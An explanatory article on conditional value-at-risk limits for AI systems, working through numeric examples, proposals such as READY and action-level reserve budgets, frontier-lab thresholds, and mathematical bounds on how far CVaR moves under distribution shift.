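# Whether tail-risk limits such as CVaR stay valid when deployment conditions change

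## What a CVaR limit measures and what it means for it to stay valid

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. It comes from finance, where banking regulators first used a simpler measure called value-at-risk in their rules and later moved to CVaR. Engineers have since used CVaR in machine learning, and some recent proposals for AI set a limit under which a system may be deployed only if its CVaR stays below a stated figure.

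Anyone who applies a CVaR limit has to check it on past or test data. The system then gets new users, takes on more work, gains tools, and perhaps runs on a stronger model. Whether the limit stays valid after these changes depends on what people wanted it to do, which is less obvious than the definition suggests.

### From losses to a tail budget

A loss measures how bad an outcome is, in a stated unit such as dollars or deaths, with larger numbers meaning worse outcomes. The loss distribution is the range of possible losses and their probabilities. The tail level, β, is the share of outcomes excluded from the tail, so at β = 0.99 the tail is the worst 1% of outcomes. Value-at-risk (VaR) at that level is the smallest loss that at most 1% of outcomes exceed, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1%. The tail budget, B, is the highest CVaR that whoever sets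 the limit will accept, so the limit is CVaR ≤ B.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost even when its worst outcomes far exceed that limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) shows this in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, here to move simulated robots. A robot that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10. That is within the paper's budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averages 100. (The paper labels CVaR by the share of episodes in the tail, so its CVaR at 0.1 is CVaR at β = 0.9 here.) When the paper tested five standard algorithms, all designed to constrain average cost, on three navigation tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the budget on average, so the results are only partly due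 to tail risk that the average hides. The clearest example of hidden risk is an algorithm called CPO, which had an average cost of 19 but averaged 139 in the worst tenth.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR in one go. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, then extended it to distributions with jumps in them, which include any finite list of test runs. The formula is

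CVaR = min over c of { c + E[(L − c)⁺] / (1 − β) }

where L is the loss, (L − c)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c (zero if it does not), and E is the average over all outcomes. One picks a trial threshold c, works out the average excess above it, divides by the size of the tail, and adds c back. The lowest value that any c can give is CVaR, and the smallest c that gives it is VaR. A useful by-product is that every c yields a figure at least as large as CVaR. To show that a system meets its budget, it is enough to find one c whose figure is at or below B, and nobody has to locate VaR first.

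*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses the same formula, with the same β, for models that generate samples by removing noise step by step. The paper notes that VaR depends on the distribution the model's outputs are drawn from, then drops the symbol for that distribution to simplify the notation. This is reasonable in the paper, but the distribution matters a good deal once a system is in use, because CVaR is a property of a distribution of losses rather than of the model itself. Rockafellar and Uryasev start from a distribution that is known and does not depend on the decision under study. Neither assumption is safe for an AI system with real users.

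CVaR is also coherent, which VaR is not. Coherence, a term from the mathematician Philippe Artzner and his co-authors, requires four conditions. A certain loss has a risk equal to its amount; a system whose losses are never larger than another's has no more risk; multiplying every loss by a factor multiplies the risk by the same factor; and the risk of two things together is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR fails the last condition. Suppose an agent has two tools, each with an independent 0.8% chance per run of causing a $20,000 loss. At β = 0.99, each tool has a VaR of zero because it fails in fewer than 1% of runs. Together they cause at least one loss in about 1.6% of runs, so the pair has a VaR of $20,000. CVaR is $16,000 for each tool and about $20,100 for the pair, well under the sum of $32,000. Someone who uses VaR to approve components one at a time could therefore approve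 both tools without seeing their combined risk.

### A thousand runs

Suppose a company tests an agent on 1,000 runs, of which 980 lose nothing, 15 lose $1,000 each, and 5 lose $20,000 each. For now, we treat these runs as the whole distribution and set aside how well a sample of that size captures rare events.

At β = 0.99 the tail is the worst ten runs: the five that lost $20,000 and five of those that lost $1,000. The CVaR is their average loss, $10,500. VaR is $1,000, since only five runs lost more than that. With a tail budget of $12,000 the agent passes even though five runs lost $20,000 each, because the budget limits only the average loss in the tail.

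The formula gives the same result. With c = $1,000, five runs each exceed the threshold by $19,000, an average of $95 over all 1,000 runs. Dividing by 0.01 gives $9,500, and adding c back gives $10,500. A worse guess for c would still have shown compliance, since c = 0 gives $11,500 and c = $2,000 gives $11,000, both within the budget.

Now vary the large losses and leave the fifteen $1,000 losses alone.

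| Large losses in 1,000 runs | Average loss per run | VaR | CVaR | Within $12,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of $20,000 | $115 | $1,000 | $10,500 | Yes |
| 10 of $20,000 | $215 | $1,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 5 of $100,000 | $515 | $1,000 | $50,500 | No |
| 20 of $20,000 | $415 | $20,000 | $20,000 | No |

VaR stays the same if the number of large losses doubles or if each one becomes five times as big. Rockafellar and Uryasev call it a very serious shortcoming that VaR gives no indication of how bad the losses beyond it are. When VaR does change, it can jump, from $1,000 with ten large losses to $20,000 with eleven.

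CVaR has a blind spot too, and it gets less attention. CVaR stops rising once the largest possible loss is common enough to fill the worst 1% of runs. Ten $20,000 losses per thousand runs already do this, so going from ten to twenty leaves CVaR at $20,000, although the number of disasters doubles and the average loss per run rises. This agent would therefore stay within a $20,000 CVaR budget whether it caused ten such losses per thousand runs or two hundred.

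Whether an agent passes also depends on choices that are easy to leave unstated, such as the tail level β. If β rises from 0.99 to 0.992, so that the tail is the worst eight runs, the original agent has a CVaR of $12,875 and fails. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR changes smoothly with the tail level, without the jumps of VaR, but a small change in β can still push CVaR past the limit.

The handling of ties also affects the result. Fifteen runs share the $1,000 loss, but only five of them belong in the tail, and the 2002 definition counts only those five. Some authors instead average every loss at or above VaR, which gives $5,750, while others average only the losses strictly above it, which gives $20,000. Two auditors with identical data could therefore both believe they had computed "the average of the tail" and still disagree about whether a $12,000 budget was met.

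### Three meanings of "valid"

The agent passes at $10,500 and goes into use. Call the test outcomes on which the company fixed its figures and settings the calibration data, and the probabilities of the losses that the agent produces in use the deployment distribution. Someone who then says that the limit is still valid could mean any of these:

1. The measurement is still right. The CVaR from the calibration data is, near enough, the CVaR of the deployment distribution.
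2. The control still works. The setting that the company fixed on the calibration data, such as a filter threshold or a rule for when a person checks the output, still keeps CVaR in deployment within B.
3. The budget still means the same. A CVaR of B still stands for the amount of harm that people agreed to tolerate when they chose B.

A control can keep the agent within its budget even when the recorded CVaR is out of date. If the rare $20,000 losses grow to $22,000, CVaR rises to $11,500, which makes the recorded figure wrong but is still within the budget. If the rare losses instead double in number and the company promptly measures again, it gets a correct reading of $20,000, but the control has failed to keep the agent within its budget.

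A control can be fragile even when the measurements are sound. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for a particular kind of office work, with a tail budget as an optional extra condition. In a test on 750 clinical audits, the agent stated its confidence in each finished answer, and answers below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. Swapping one model for another with the same benchmark score while keeping the same threshold would therefore be risky.

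A control with no safety margin can run into trouble even before deployment, on new cases from the same pool. Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. When they aimed exactly at the target, only 46% of the resulting policies qualified, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points above it. These figures concern reliability, not CVaR, and qualifying required a statistical lower bound above the target, so a policy could fail to qualify without being bad. They claim qualification only for the population and version they tested.

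There may also be no setting that meets the limit and still lets the system do its task. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened four families of safety constraint in navigation among dense hazards, the robots nearly stopped doing the task, but their worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130, compared with the budget of 25. On two simulated locomotion tasks, however, several methods brought the tail within the budget and kept performance up. A control that fails after conditions change may therefore need more than a new threshold.

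A per-run CVaR limit can stop reflecting what the people who set it intended, even when the measurement is still accurate and the control still works. Suppose the agent goes from 1,000 runs a month to 100,000, with the same share of losses of each size. CVaR per run is still $10,500, and the control keeps it under $12,000, but total losses rise from $115,000 a month to $11.5 million. If the people who chose $12,000 had a monthly bill of about $100,000 in mind, the limit no longer expresses their view, and re-measuring CVaR per run will not reveal this. Tetteh and Fleming's budget likewise applies to the total cost of one episode and does not cap the sum over many.

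The obvious fix is to define the loss over a period. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual monitoring of AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a specified time horizon. That is an average rather than a tail measure, but a tail budget can also use a time horizon. If runs fail independently, the CVaR of the monthly total is roughly $250,000 at 1,000 runs and about $12.7 million at 100,000. It rises only about fiftyfold for a hundredfold increase in runs because independent failures partly average out. A monthly budget would therefore have reflected the growth that the per-run budget left out.

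Other proposals include usage directly in the risk estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits on misuse should be based on expected harm and account for the conditions under which a developer releases a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) multiplies a model's training compute by a factor for its autonomy and a factor for its reach, and has a coordinator recompute the score whenever the reach changes. One weakness is that the reach factor is relative to the most widely deployed model in the sector, so if every model's reach doubled, the factor would not change even though more people would be exposed.

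### What can change in deployment

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the calibration data and the deployment distribution. It covers most, but not all, of what can go wrong with a tail limit, and the causes differ enough to be worth separating.

- Different inputs. New users ask for new things, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes less rare. This is the step from five large losses to ten, and it upsets the measurement first. Mathematicians can bound how far CVaR moves, given a bound on how far the probabilities move.
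- Larger scale. More runs need not alter the distribution of loss per run at all. What changes is the harm that a per-run budget lets through.
- New capabilities or permissions. An agent that could draft a payment can now send one. The same mistake at the same frequency costs more, as when the five losses of $20,000 become losses of $100,000.
- Adapting adversaries. Attackers study the filter and look for whatever it lets through, so the choice of control setting itself alters the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume this away: in their framework the probabilities do not depend on the decision, and they need that for the convexity results behind their computational shortcuts.
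- Losses that become correlated. If one faulty update can make every run in a month fail together, each run may still have the same loss distribution as before, with a CVaR of $10,500. The CVaR of the monthly total over 1,000 runs can then climb from about $250,000 to as much as $10.5 million, the most that coherence permits.
- A new type of harm. The company counted dollars, and the agent starts leaking medical records. The dollar CVaR can be accurate and within budget throughout, because the leak was never part of the loss.

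## How AI risk frameworks set their limits

Most of the limits AI companies and legislators have adopted so far concern what a model can do, or how large a catastrophe must be before a law applies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) sets out the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. None of that wording includes CVaR or any other average over the worst outcomes. Tail-risk limits and explicit formulas for expected harm come from research proposals. The choice of quantity matters because a change in deployment can sharply raise one quantity and leave another unchanged.

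### Capabilities and catastrophes

A capability threshold is an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to add safeguards. OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, has two such thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It can reach the upper one, Critical, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Google DeepMind's framework, dated September 2025, refers instead to help with cyberattacks that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is close to a limit on average harm, but it includes no figure. Anthropic had left its exact threshold for cyberattacks undecided, and in February 2026 it dropped them from its thresholds and kept two for chemical and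 biological weapons.

These differences mattered in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to it.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test for a capability before release, and outsiders can in principle repeat the test, although companies often rely on private tests. The drawback is that these thresholds don't account for the scale of deployment, since a model has the same capabilities whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million.

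California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead define catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm. They require developers to mitigate risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A fixed threshold is easy to understand and debate in public, and legislators can set one without estimating a loss distribution. But it defines only where the tail begins, and does not limit the probability of such a loss or the average loss beyond that point. SB 53 also penalises developers only for departing from their own frameworks, so the $1 billion figure does not act as a cap.

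*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses why AI companies do not simply state how much risk they will accept, although regulators in other industries do. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The paper calls such limits risk thresholds. It also notes that the EU AI Act uses training compute to identify models that pose systemic risk, and suggests that risk thresholds could meet the Act's call for risk management that considers both severity and probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the Act's code of practice as one possible way to enforce a threshold common to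 all companies.

The case for risk thresholds is that they are defined directly in terms of what society cares about, and that setting them in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever level of risk is convenient. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

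This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it becomes a problem when conditions change. Anyone who derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold must make assumptions about who will use the model, how many users there will be and which safeguards will hold. If use then grows tenfold, the risk may rise well above the level that justified the capability threshold, but the model won't cross that threshold because its capabilities haven't changed. The aviation figure has a weakness similar to that of a per-run CVaR limit. It is a rate, so doubling the flight-hours at the permitted rate doubles the expected number of failures.

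### Limits on the tail

Chatrath and colleagues' READY, a procedure for qualifying AI agents, allows for a tail budget when some failures do far more damage than others. The organisation first decides how to score a loss, which β to use, how large the budget B is, and how much statistical confidence it wants. It also fixes the oversight policy, the rule for which outputs go to a human reviewer. It does all this before anyone looks at the results on held-out cases, which played no part in choosing the policy. The order matters because small adjustments can decide whether an agent passes. The agent with a thousand test runs in the previous section passed at β = 0.99 and failed at β = 0.992, so a company that chose β after seeing the losses could choose whether to pass.

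READY then uses the bootstrap to estimate an upper confidence bound on CVaR. It draws many samples from the held-out cases, each as large as the original set and with repeated cases allowed, and computes CVaR for each sample. The upper bound is a high percentile of these values. The agent passes only if that bound is no greater than B.

This test is much harder to pass than it may sound. The same thousand runs had a CVaR of $10,500, within the $12,000 budget. But in about one resample in fifteen, the five $20,000 losses become nine or more. Nine such losses give a CVaR of $18,100, so that is the 95% upper bound, and the agent fails. If losses kept the same proportions, the company would need about 22,000 runs to pass, because so few runs fall in the tail.

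Chatrath and colleagues add rules against false confidence. If several cases come from one patient or customer, the bootstrap must resample them together because they are not independent evidence. If the loss depends on something nobody measured, such as how well reviewers would have done, the organisation must include that uncertainty in the bound or report the result as conditional on an assumption. If the tail has too few cases for a usable bound, the result must be reported as "insufficient evidence", and nobody may relax the budget to avoid this.

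The bootstrap only resamples observed losses, so it never produces a run worse than the worst one in the test. The clinical audit that Chatrath and colleagues used to demonstrate READY concerned the reliability target, so the tail budget is specified but has no results to support it yet.

READY does calculate a margin for its reliability target. The audit assumed that human reviewers correctly resolve 90% of the cases they receive. Chatrath and colleagues then calculated how far that rate could fall before each agent missed the 76% reliability target. Claude Sonnet 5 still qualifies at a rate of 67.7%, and GPT-5.4 at 80.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna needs 89.0%, so a drop from 90% to 88% would disqualify it. A tail budget could come with the same kind of margin, which a buyer would probably want to know. In the thousand-run example, CVaR reaches $12,000 once the $20,000 losses become about 16% more frequent.

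Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, uses ideas from insurance to propose a limit that applies while an agent is working. When the agent proposes an action with outside effects, such as issuing a large refund, software estimates how much more the action could lose than a safe default, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve. This estimate plus a margin is the action's reserve. If the reserve fits within what is left of a fixed budget, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software carries out the default or calls in a person. The software deducts each approved action's full reserve from the budget, even if the action causes no loss.

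Each reserve must cover the extra loss from its action except with some small probability, and these probabilities must sum to at most α. This guarantees that the chance of total extra losses ever exceeding total reserves is at most α. Since total reserves cannot exceed the budget, the budget is in effect a limit on the VaR of the total extra loss, at β = 1 − α. Unlike a CVaR budget, it does not restrict how large the loss can be when a reserve proves too small. Chen also uses a family of risk measures that are not coherent, since doubling every loss need not double the measured risk.

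Chen's budget handles growth in volume better than a per-run limit because it covers the whole sequence of actions. But the guarantee gets harder to support with data as the sequence gets longer. If α is 5% and the operator spreads it evenly over 1,000 actions, each reserve is allowed to fail once in 20,000 times. Over 100,000 actions, the allowed rate falls to once in 2 million, and few operators will have data on losses that rare.

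Some growth also doesn't count against the budget. Chen sorts actions into seven classes and treats three as approved in advance, with no reserve: reading data, adding records, and payments below a set cap. The software is supposed to detect when an agent splits one large refund into several small ones, but a hundredfold rise in genuine small refunds would use none of the budget.

Chen tested the system in four settings, including a database and records of simulated retail and airline service. The reserve capital needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference, so an operator could not reuse one setting's budget in another. In a live database test, the system prevented losses at low budgets for all three models tested. The models differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal, so swapping the model can change how much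 reserve the same task requires. Chen deferred testing whether the reserves cover losses on held-out data as often as they are supposed to, which is the most important check of the guarantee.

### What an average leaves out

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* credits Koessler and colleagues with proposing expected harm as the natural unit for limits on misuse. Their own definition of risk is looser, a combination of likelihood and severity, and it would equally allow a limit on the chance of exceeding some given loss. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* turns the idea into a formula. For each kind of attack,

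expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The method subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI and adds up the remainder over all kinds of attack. It then multiplies the total by an exposure scalar that depends on how the developer releases the model. The scalar is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. For trusted access, which is limited to vetted customers, it is between 0.001 and 0.09, depending on how skilled the attackers are.

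For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, this gives about $68 billion of added cyber harm a year with public access, $136 billion with open weights and $0.3 billion with trusted access. The paper states that the scalars are guesses, and so are most of the other inputs. The paper makes a strong claim only about public access, where the estimate stays above $1 billion a year across the whole plausible range for the total cost of cybercrime.

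Expected harm is a useful basis for limits because it can be added up across different kinds of attack, puts differently worded company thresholds into one unit, and rises when more people get access. Developers can also use it to work out how much their safeguards have to achieve. On the paper's figures, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to bring expected harm below $1 billion.

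Expected harm does not describe how the harm is distributed. It also changes with deployment conditions. Suppose that with public access, attackers would use a model to attack small firms 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost $1 million on average. Expected harm is $10 million a year. The developer allows only trusted customers, which multiplies expected harm by a scalar of 0.009 and reduces it to $90,000. Later the number of attempts doubles, the probability of success triples, and the developer releases the weights, which raises the scalar to 2. Expected harm is now 2,000 × 0.03 × $1 million × 2, or $120 million, about 1,300 times the earlier figure.

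These numbers would be the same whether every successful attack cost $1 million or 99 out of 100 cost nothing and the remaining one cost $100 million. The table assumes that attacks succeed independently and that the scalar changes the number of attempts.

| | Every success costs $1 million | One success in 100 costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year, before | $90,000 | $90,000 |
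| Expected harm per year, after | $120 million | $120 million |
| CVaR of the yearly total at β = 0.99, before | about $1.4 million | about $9 million |
| CVaR of the yearly total at β = 0.99, after | about $150 million | about $500 million |

The expected harm alone is not enough to tell the two situations apart, before or after the change. It is also not enough to work out how much the tail has grown, since the yearly CVaR rises about 110-fold in one case and 55-fold in the other. Like the per-run limit in the previous section, a CVaR per successful attack would not reflect the growth at all.

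The same thing happens with the paper's own figures. Its worst kind of attack, a strategic compromise on a national scale, costs $10 billion per success. With public access, AI adds 0.00024 such successes a year, or about one every 4,000 years, which contributes $2.4 million to a total of $68 billion. If these attacks became 100 times more likely, AI would add about one every 42 years, but the total would rise by only about 0.35%. About 73% of the total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing, commodity malware and email fraud.

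Restricting access can look more effective against the worst attacks than it is. Moving from public to trusted access cuts the paper's estimate of total harm more than 200-fold, because vetting keeps out most low-skilled criminals. Harm from the most capable attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers, falls only about elevenfold. These ratios depend on guessed values, but it is plausible that vetting reduces total harm more than it reduces harm from the most capable attackers, and a developer who tracked only the total would miss the difference. A tail budget is most useful when losses differ by orders of magnitude and the common ones dominate the average.

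The paper comes closest to a tail measure in its section on biological weapons. It sketches a limit that would apply if AI raised the probability of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated estimates. Using a high percentile takes account of how wrong the estimates might be, but the limit is still on the probability of an attack and does not include how many people the attack would harm. The expert estimates it needs do not yet exist.

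### Checking again after a change

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that nine of twelve company policies include requirements on how often to evaluate models. Regular evaluation helps with slow changes, but new tools or a new group of users can arrive the day after an evaluation.

Koessler and colleagues describe a process in which a company estimates risk before major decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. If the estimated risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates it again. This process covers a new model or a planned release of weights, but it is less helpful for a gradual rise in use, which may happen without any major decision.

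Under Chen's rule, the most definite of these, an approval is valid only while the relevant data, the remaining budget and the versions of the contract and policy match what they were when the software set the reserve. If anything differs, the software must set a new reserve or carry out the safe default. This protects against changes in the few moments between approval and action. The rule does not clearly cover changes to the agent itself, because the contract specifies the version of the software that estimates losses but does not list the model that proposes the actions, even though Chen's own test found that models differ in how much reserve they use up.

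READY requires a fresh set of held-out cases if anyone alters the oversight policy after seeing the results. If the policy intervenes while the agent is working, nobody can evaluate a new version by replaying old runs, because the agent would have behaved differently under it. A qualification covers only the version and kind of cases tested, so Chatrath and colleagues recommend monitoring after deployment, but they do not specify what should trigger a new test. Users can recalculate the expected-harm formula for a new volume or release condition, but the paper offers the result as a guide for setting thresholds and does not require them to recalculate. The macro-prudential proposal described earlier does require its coordinator to do so.

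A new test also needs a rule for weak evidence, because little data is available just after a change. READY's tail budget uses an upper bound on the loss, so an agent with too little data does not pass. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead proposes a lower bound for its lowest cyber threshold, which applies only when the lower bound on the model's success rate in the simulated network attack is above zero. To reach the threshold, the model must succeed completely at least once within a fixed computing budget, which a determined attacker could exceed. A model that fails all ten attempts stays below the threshold, although ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%.

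## How far CVaR can move when the loss distribution changes

A developer who changes an agent, or sees its use change, needs to know how wrong the old CVaR might now be. If they can measure how far the loss distribution has moved, they can calculate an upper bound on the new CVaR. There are several ways to measure that movement, and a bound that works well for one kind of change can be useless for another.

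### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR has a second definition, known as its dual form, which always gives the same number as the first. Start with the old loss distribution and change the probabilities, under the rule that no outcome may become more than 1/(1 − β) times likelier and no new outcome may appear. CVaR is the highest average loss that any such change can produce. In symbols, following Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*,

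CVaR = max over Q of { average of L under Q, where Q(x) ≤ P(x) / (1 − β) for every outcome x }

where P stands for the old probabilities and Q for the changed ones.

The agent from earlier had 980 test runs that lost nothing, 15 that lost $1,000 and 5 that lost $20,000. Each run has a probability of 0.001, which the rule allows to rise a hundredfold, to 0.1, at β = 0.99. The average loss is highest when each of the five worst runs gets 0.1 and the remaining half of the probability goes to five of the $1,000 runs. That average is $10,500, the same as the original CVaR. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes this worst-case average as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses the same equivalence to look for the groups on which a model does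 worst.

A CVaR limit therefore also limits the average loss under fairly large changes in the loss distribution. If the agent's CVaR is within its $12,000 budget, its average loss in deployment will also stay within $12,000, as long as no outcome becomes more than 100 times as likely and no new outcomes occur. This bound is loose, since the agent's average loss in testing was $115. Smaller changes give a tighter bound. If no outcome becomes more than four times as likely, the average loss can't exceed $460, the average of the worst quarter of the test runs.

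The limit gives no such protection to CVaR itself. Doubling the frequency of the $20,000 losses pushes CVaR over the budget, as in the earlier table, even though a factor of two is far below 100. This happens because CVaR in deployment is a worst-case average over reweightings of the deployment distribution. That distribution is already a reweighting of the old one, so a bad outcome can gain probability at both steps.

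### When known failures become more frequent

The density ratio is how many times likelier an outcome is in deployment than in the calibration data. Suppose it is at most r for every outcome. The dual form allows a further factor of 1/(1 − β) on top of that, so relative to the old distribution no outcome gains more than r/(1 − β). The highest average under that looser cap is just the old CVaR with a tail r times thinner:

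new CVaR at tail mass 1 − β ≤ old CVaR at tail mass (1 − β)/r

Tail mass here means the share of outcomes in the tail. With r = 4 and β = 0.99, the ceiling is the old distribution's CVaR at 99.75% instead of 99%, which is the average of its worst 0.25% of losses. Knowing only r, one cannot set a lower ceiling, because a deployment distribution that makes exactly that worst 0.25% four times as likely reaches this one.

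For the agent with a thousand runs, the ceiling passes $12,000 when r reaches about 1.16. At r = 2 it is $20,000, and it stays there however large r becomes, because reweighting the recorded losses cannot produce a larger one. This limit is not reassuring, because the test just happened to contain no loss above $20,000, and a longer test might well have found one.

A smooth model of the tail shows the effect better. In a Pareto distribution with tail index k, the probability that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x^k, so a smaller k means a heavier tail. CVaR is proportional to the tail mass raised to the power −1/k, so a density ratio of r can multiply CVaR by up to r^(1/k). The table compares this with a light-tailed exponential distribution.

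| Largest density ratio | Exponential tail | Pareto, index 3 | Pareto, index 2 | Pareto, index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 3.16 | 4.64 |

(The entries are the factors by which CVaR at β = 0.99 can grow.)

So the same change in the mix of outcomes can raise one system's CVaR by 25% and another's by 150%. The tail index determines which column applies, and it is hard to estimate from data.

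A cruder rule needs no model of the tail, only losses that are never negative. If the density ratio is at most r, CVaR grows by at most a factor of r. Pass-or-fail losses, scored 0 or 1, can reach this limit. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that for these losses, CVaR equals the failure rate divided by the tail mass, capped at 1. At β = 0.99, the tail mass is 0.01, so a failure rate of 0.2% gives a CVaR of 0.2, and four times as many failures give 0.8.

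The ratio r is easiest to estimate when the mix of users changes. If small firms supplied 2% of the test runs and make up 8% of deployment, while every other group shrinks, then r is 4 for the users and at most 4 for the losses. This bound holds only if the agent behaves towards each group as it did in the test, and a new model or tool may change that behavior. The groups must also be narrow enough, because these percentages would not show a change in the kinds of small firms that sign up. The ratios for successive changes multiply, so five changes that each allow a ratio of 1.03 together allow about 1.16, which is the thousand-run agent's entire margin.

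Capping the density ratio for every outcome is a strong assumption, so statisticians often prefer to limit some average of the ratios. Such a limit can still allow very large changes in the tail, which determines CVaR. The chi-squared divergence, for example, averages the squared gap between the density ratio and one. A limit of 1 on this divergence lets an event's probability rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, or from one in a million to one in 1,000. For a Pareto tail with index 2, that is enough to multiply CVaR by 10 at β = 0.99 and by about 32 at β = 0.999. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that for a whole family of such divergences, when the tail is heavy, the worst-case CVaR grows faster than the original CVaR as β approaches 1.

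### When losses change in size

If the $20,000 losses become $22,000 losses, the density ratio is infinite because the old distribution gave a $22,000 loss zero probability. Yet CVaR rises by only $1,000. Changes like this require a measure of how far losses move.

The Wasserstein-1 distance, written ρ here, is the smallest average amount by which one must alter the losses to turn one distribution into the other. With two equally long lists of runs, one sorts both lists, pairs the largest with the largest and so on down, and averages the differences. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that

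change in CVaR ≤ ρ / (1 − β)

The proof uses the threshold formula for CVaR, which divides the average excess loss over a threshold c by 1 − β, adds c, and takes the minimum over all c. For any fixed c, changing a loss by one dollar changes its excess over c by at most one dollar, so the average excess changes by at most ρ. The value of the formula at each c therefore changes by at most ρ/(1 − β), and so does the minimum, which is CVaR.

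At β = 0.99 the bound multiplies the distance by 100. If losses range from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.005 allows CVaR to move by 0.5. This can happen in practice. If no runs fail at first and then 0.5% fail completely, the average loss rises by 0.005 and CVaR rises from 0 to 0.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives an exact formula for the worst case when the loss is a convex function of the inputs and cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The multiplier grows as CVaR looks further into the tail. *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (Alzahrani, 2025) gives a guarantee for investment portfolios with the same factor, which is only 20 at β = 0.95.

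The thousand-run agent's CVaR is $1,500 under its budget, so it can tolerate a distance of $15 per run. If the losses on five of the thousand runs grow from $20,000 to $22,000, the distance is $10 and the bound equals the true new CVaR of $11,500. If every run instead costs $10 more, the distance is again $10 but CVaR rises by only $10. The bound is the same in both cases because it allows for all of the movement being in the tail.

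That assumption adds more to the worst-case CVaR as β rises. For a Pareto tail with index 2, going from β = 0.99 to β = 0.999 multiplies CVaR by about 3.2 but multiplies the allowance for a given distance by 10. Deo shows that with power-law tails, the worst case over distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance grows like a higher power of the original CVaR. With lighter tails, it grows faster than any power. Systems with the lightest tails therefore get the most pessimistic ceilings relative to their original CVaR. Deo avoids this inflation by excluding distributions with heavier tails than the data suggest, but a heavier tail is one of the things a developer might worry about after a change.

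### When a few outcomes become as bad as possible

Sometimes we know only that most runs will go as before and a small share might go very badly. Suppose losses lie between zero and a known maximum M, and a share δ of outcomes changes. Each can rise by at most M, so the Wasserstein distance is at most δM, and CVaR rises by at most δM/(1 − β). At β = 0.99, if one case in 500 changes, CVaR can rise by up to 0.2M.

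Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a sharper version under a weaker condition. They compare cumulative distributions: for each level of loss, the share of outcomes at or below it. If that share never falls by more than ε, and no loss exceeds M, then

new CVaR ≤ (ε / (1 − β)) × M + (1 − ε / (1 − β)) × old CVaR at tail mass 1 − β − ε

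In the worst case, maximum losses fill part of the tail and the worst of the old outcomes fill the rest. Moving a share δ of outcomes changes the cumulative distribution by at most δ, so the formula covers such a change with ε = δ.

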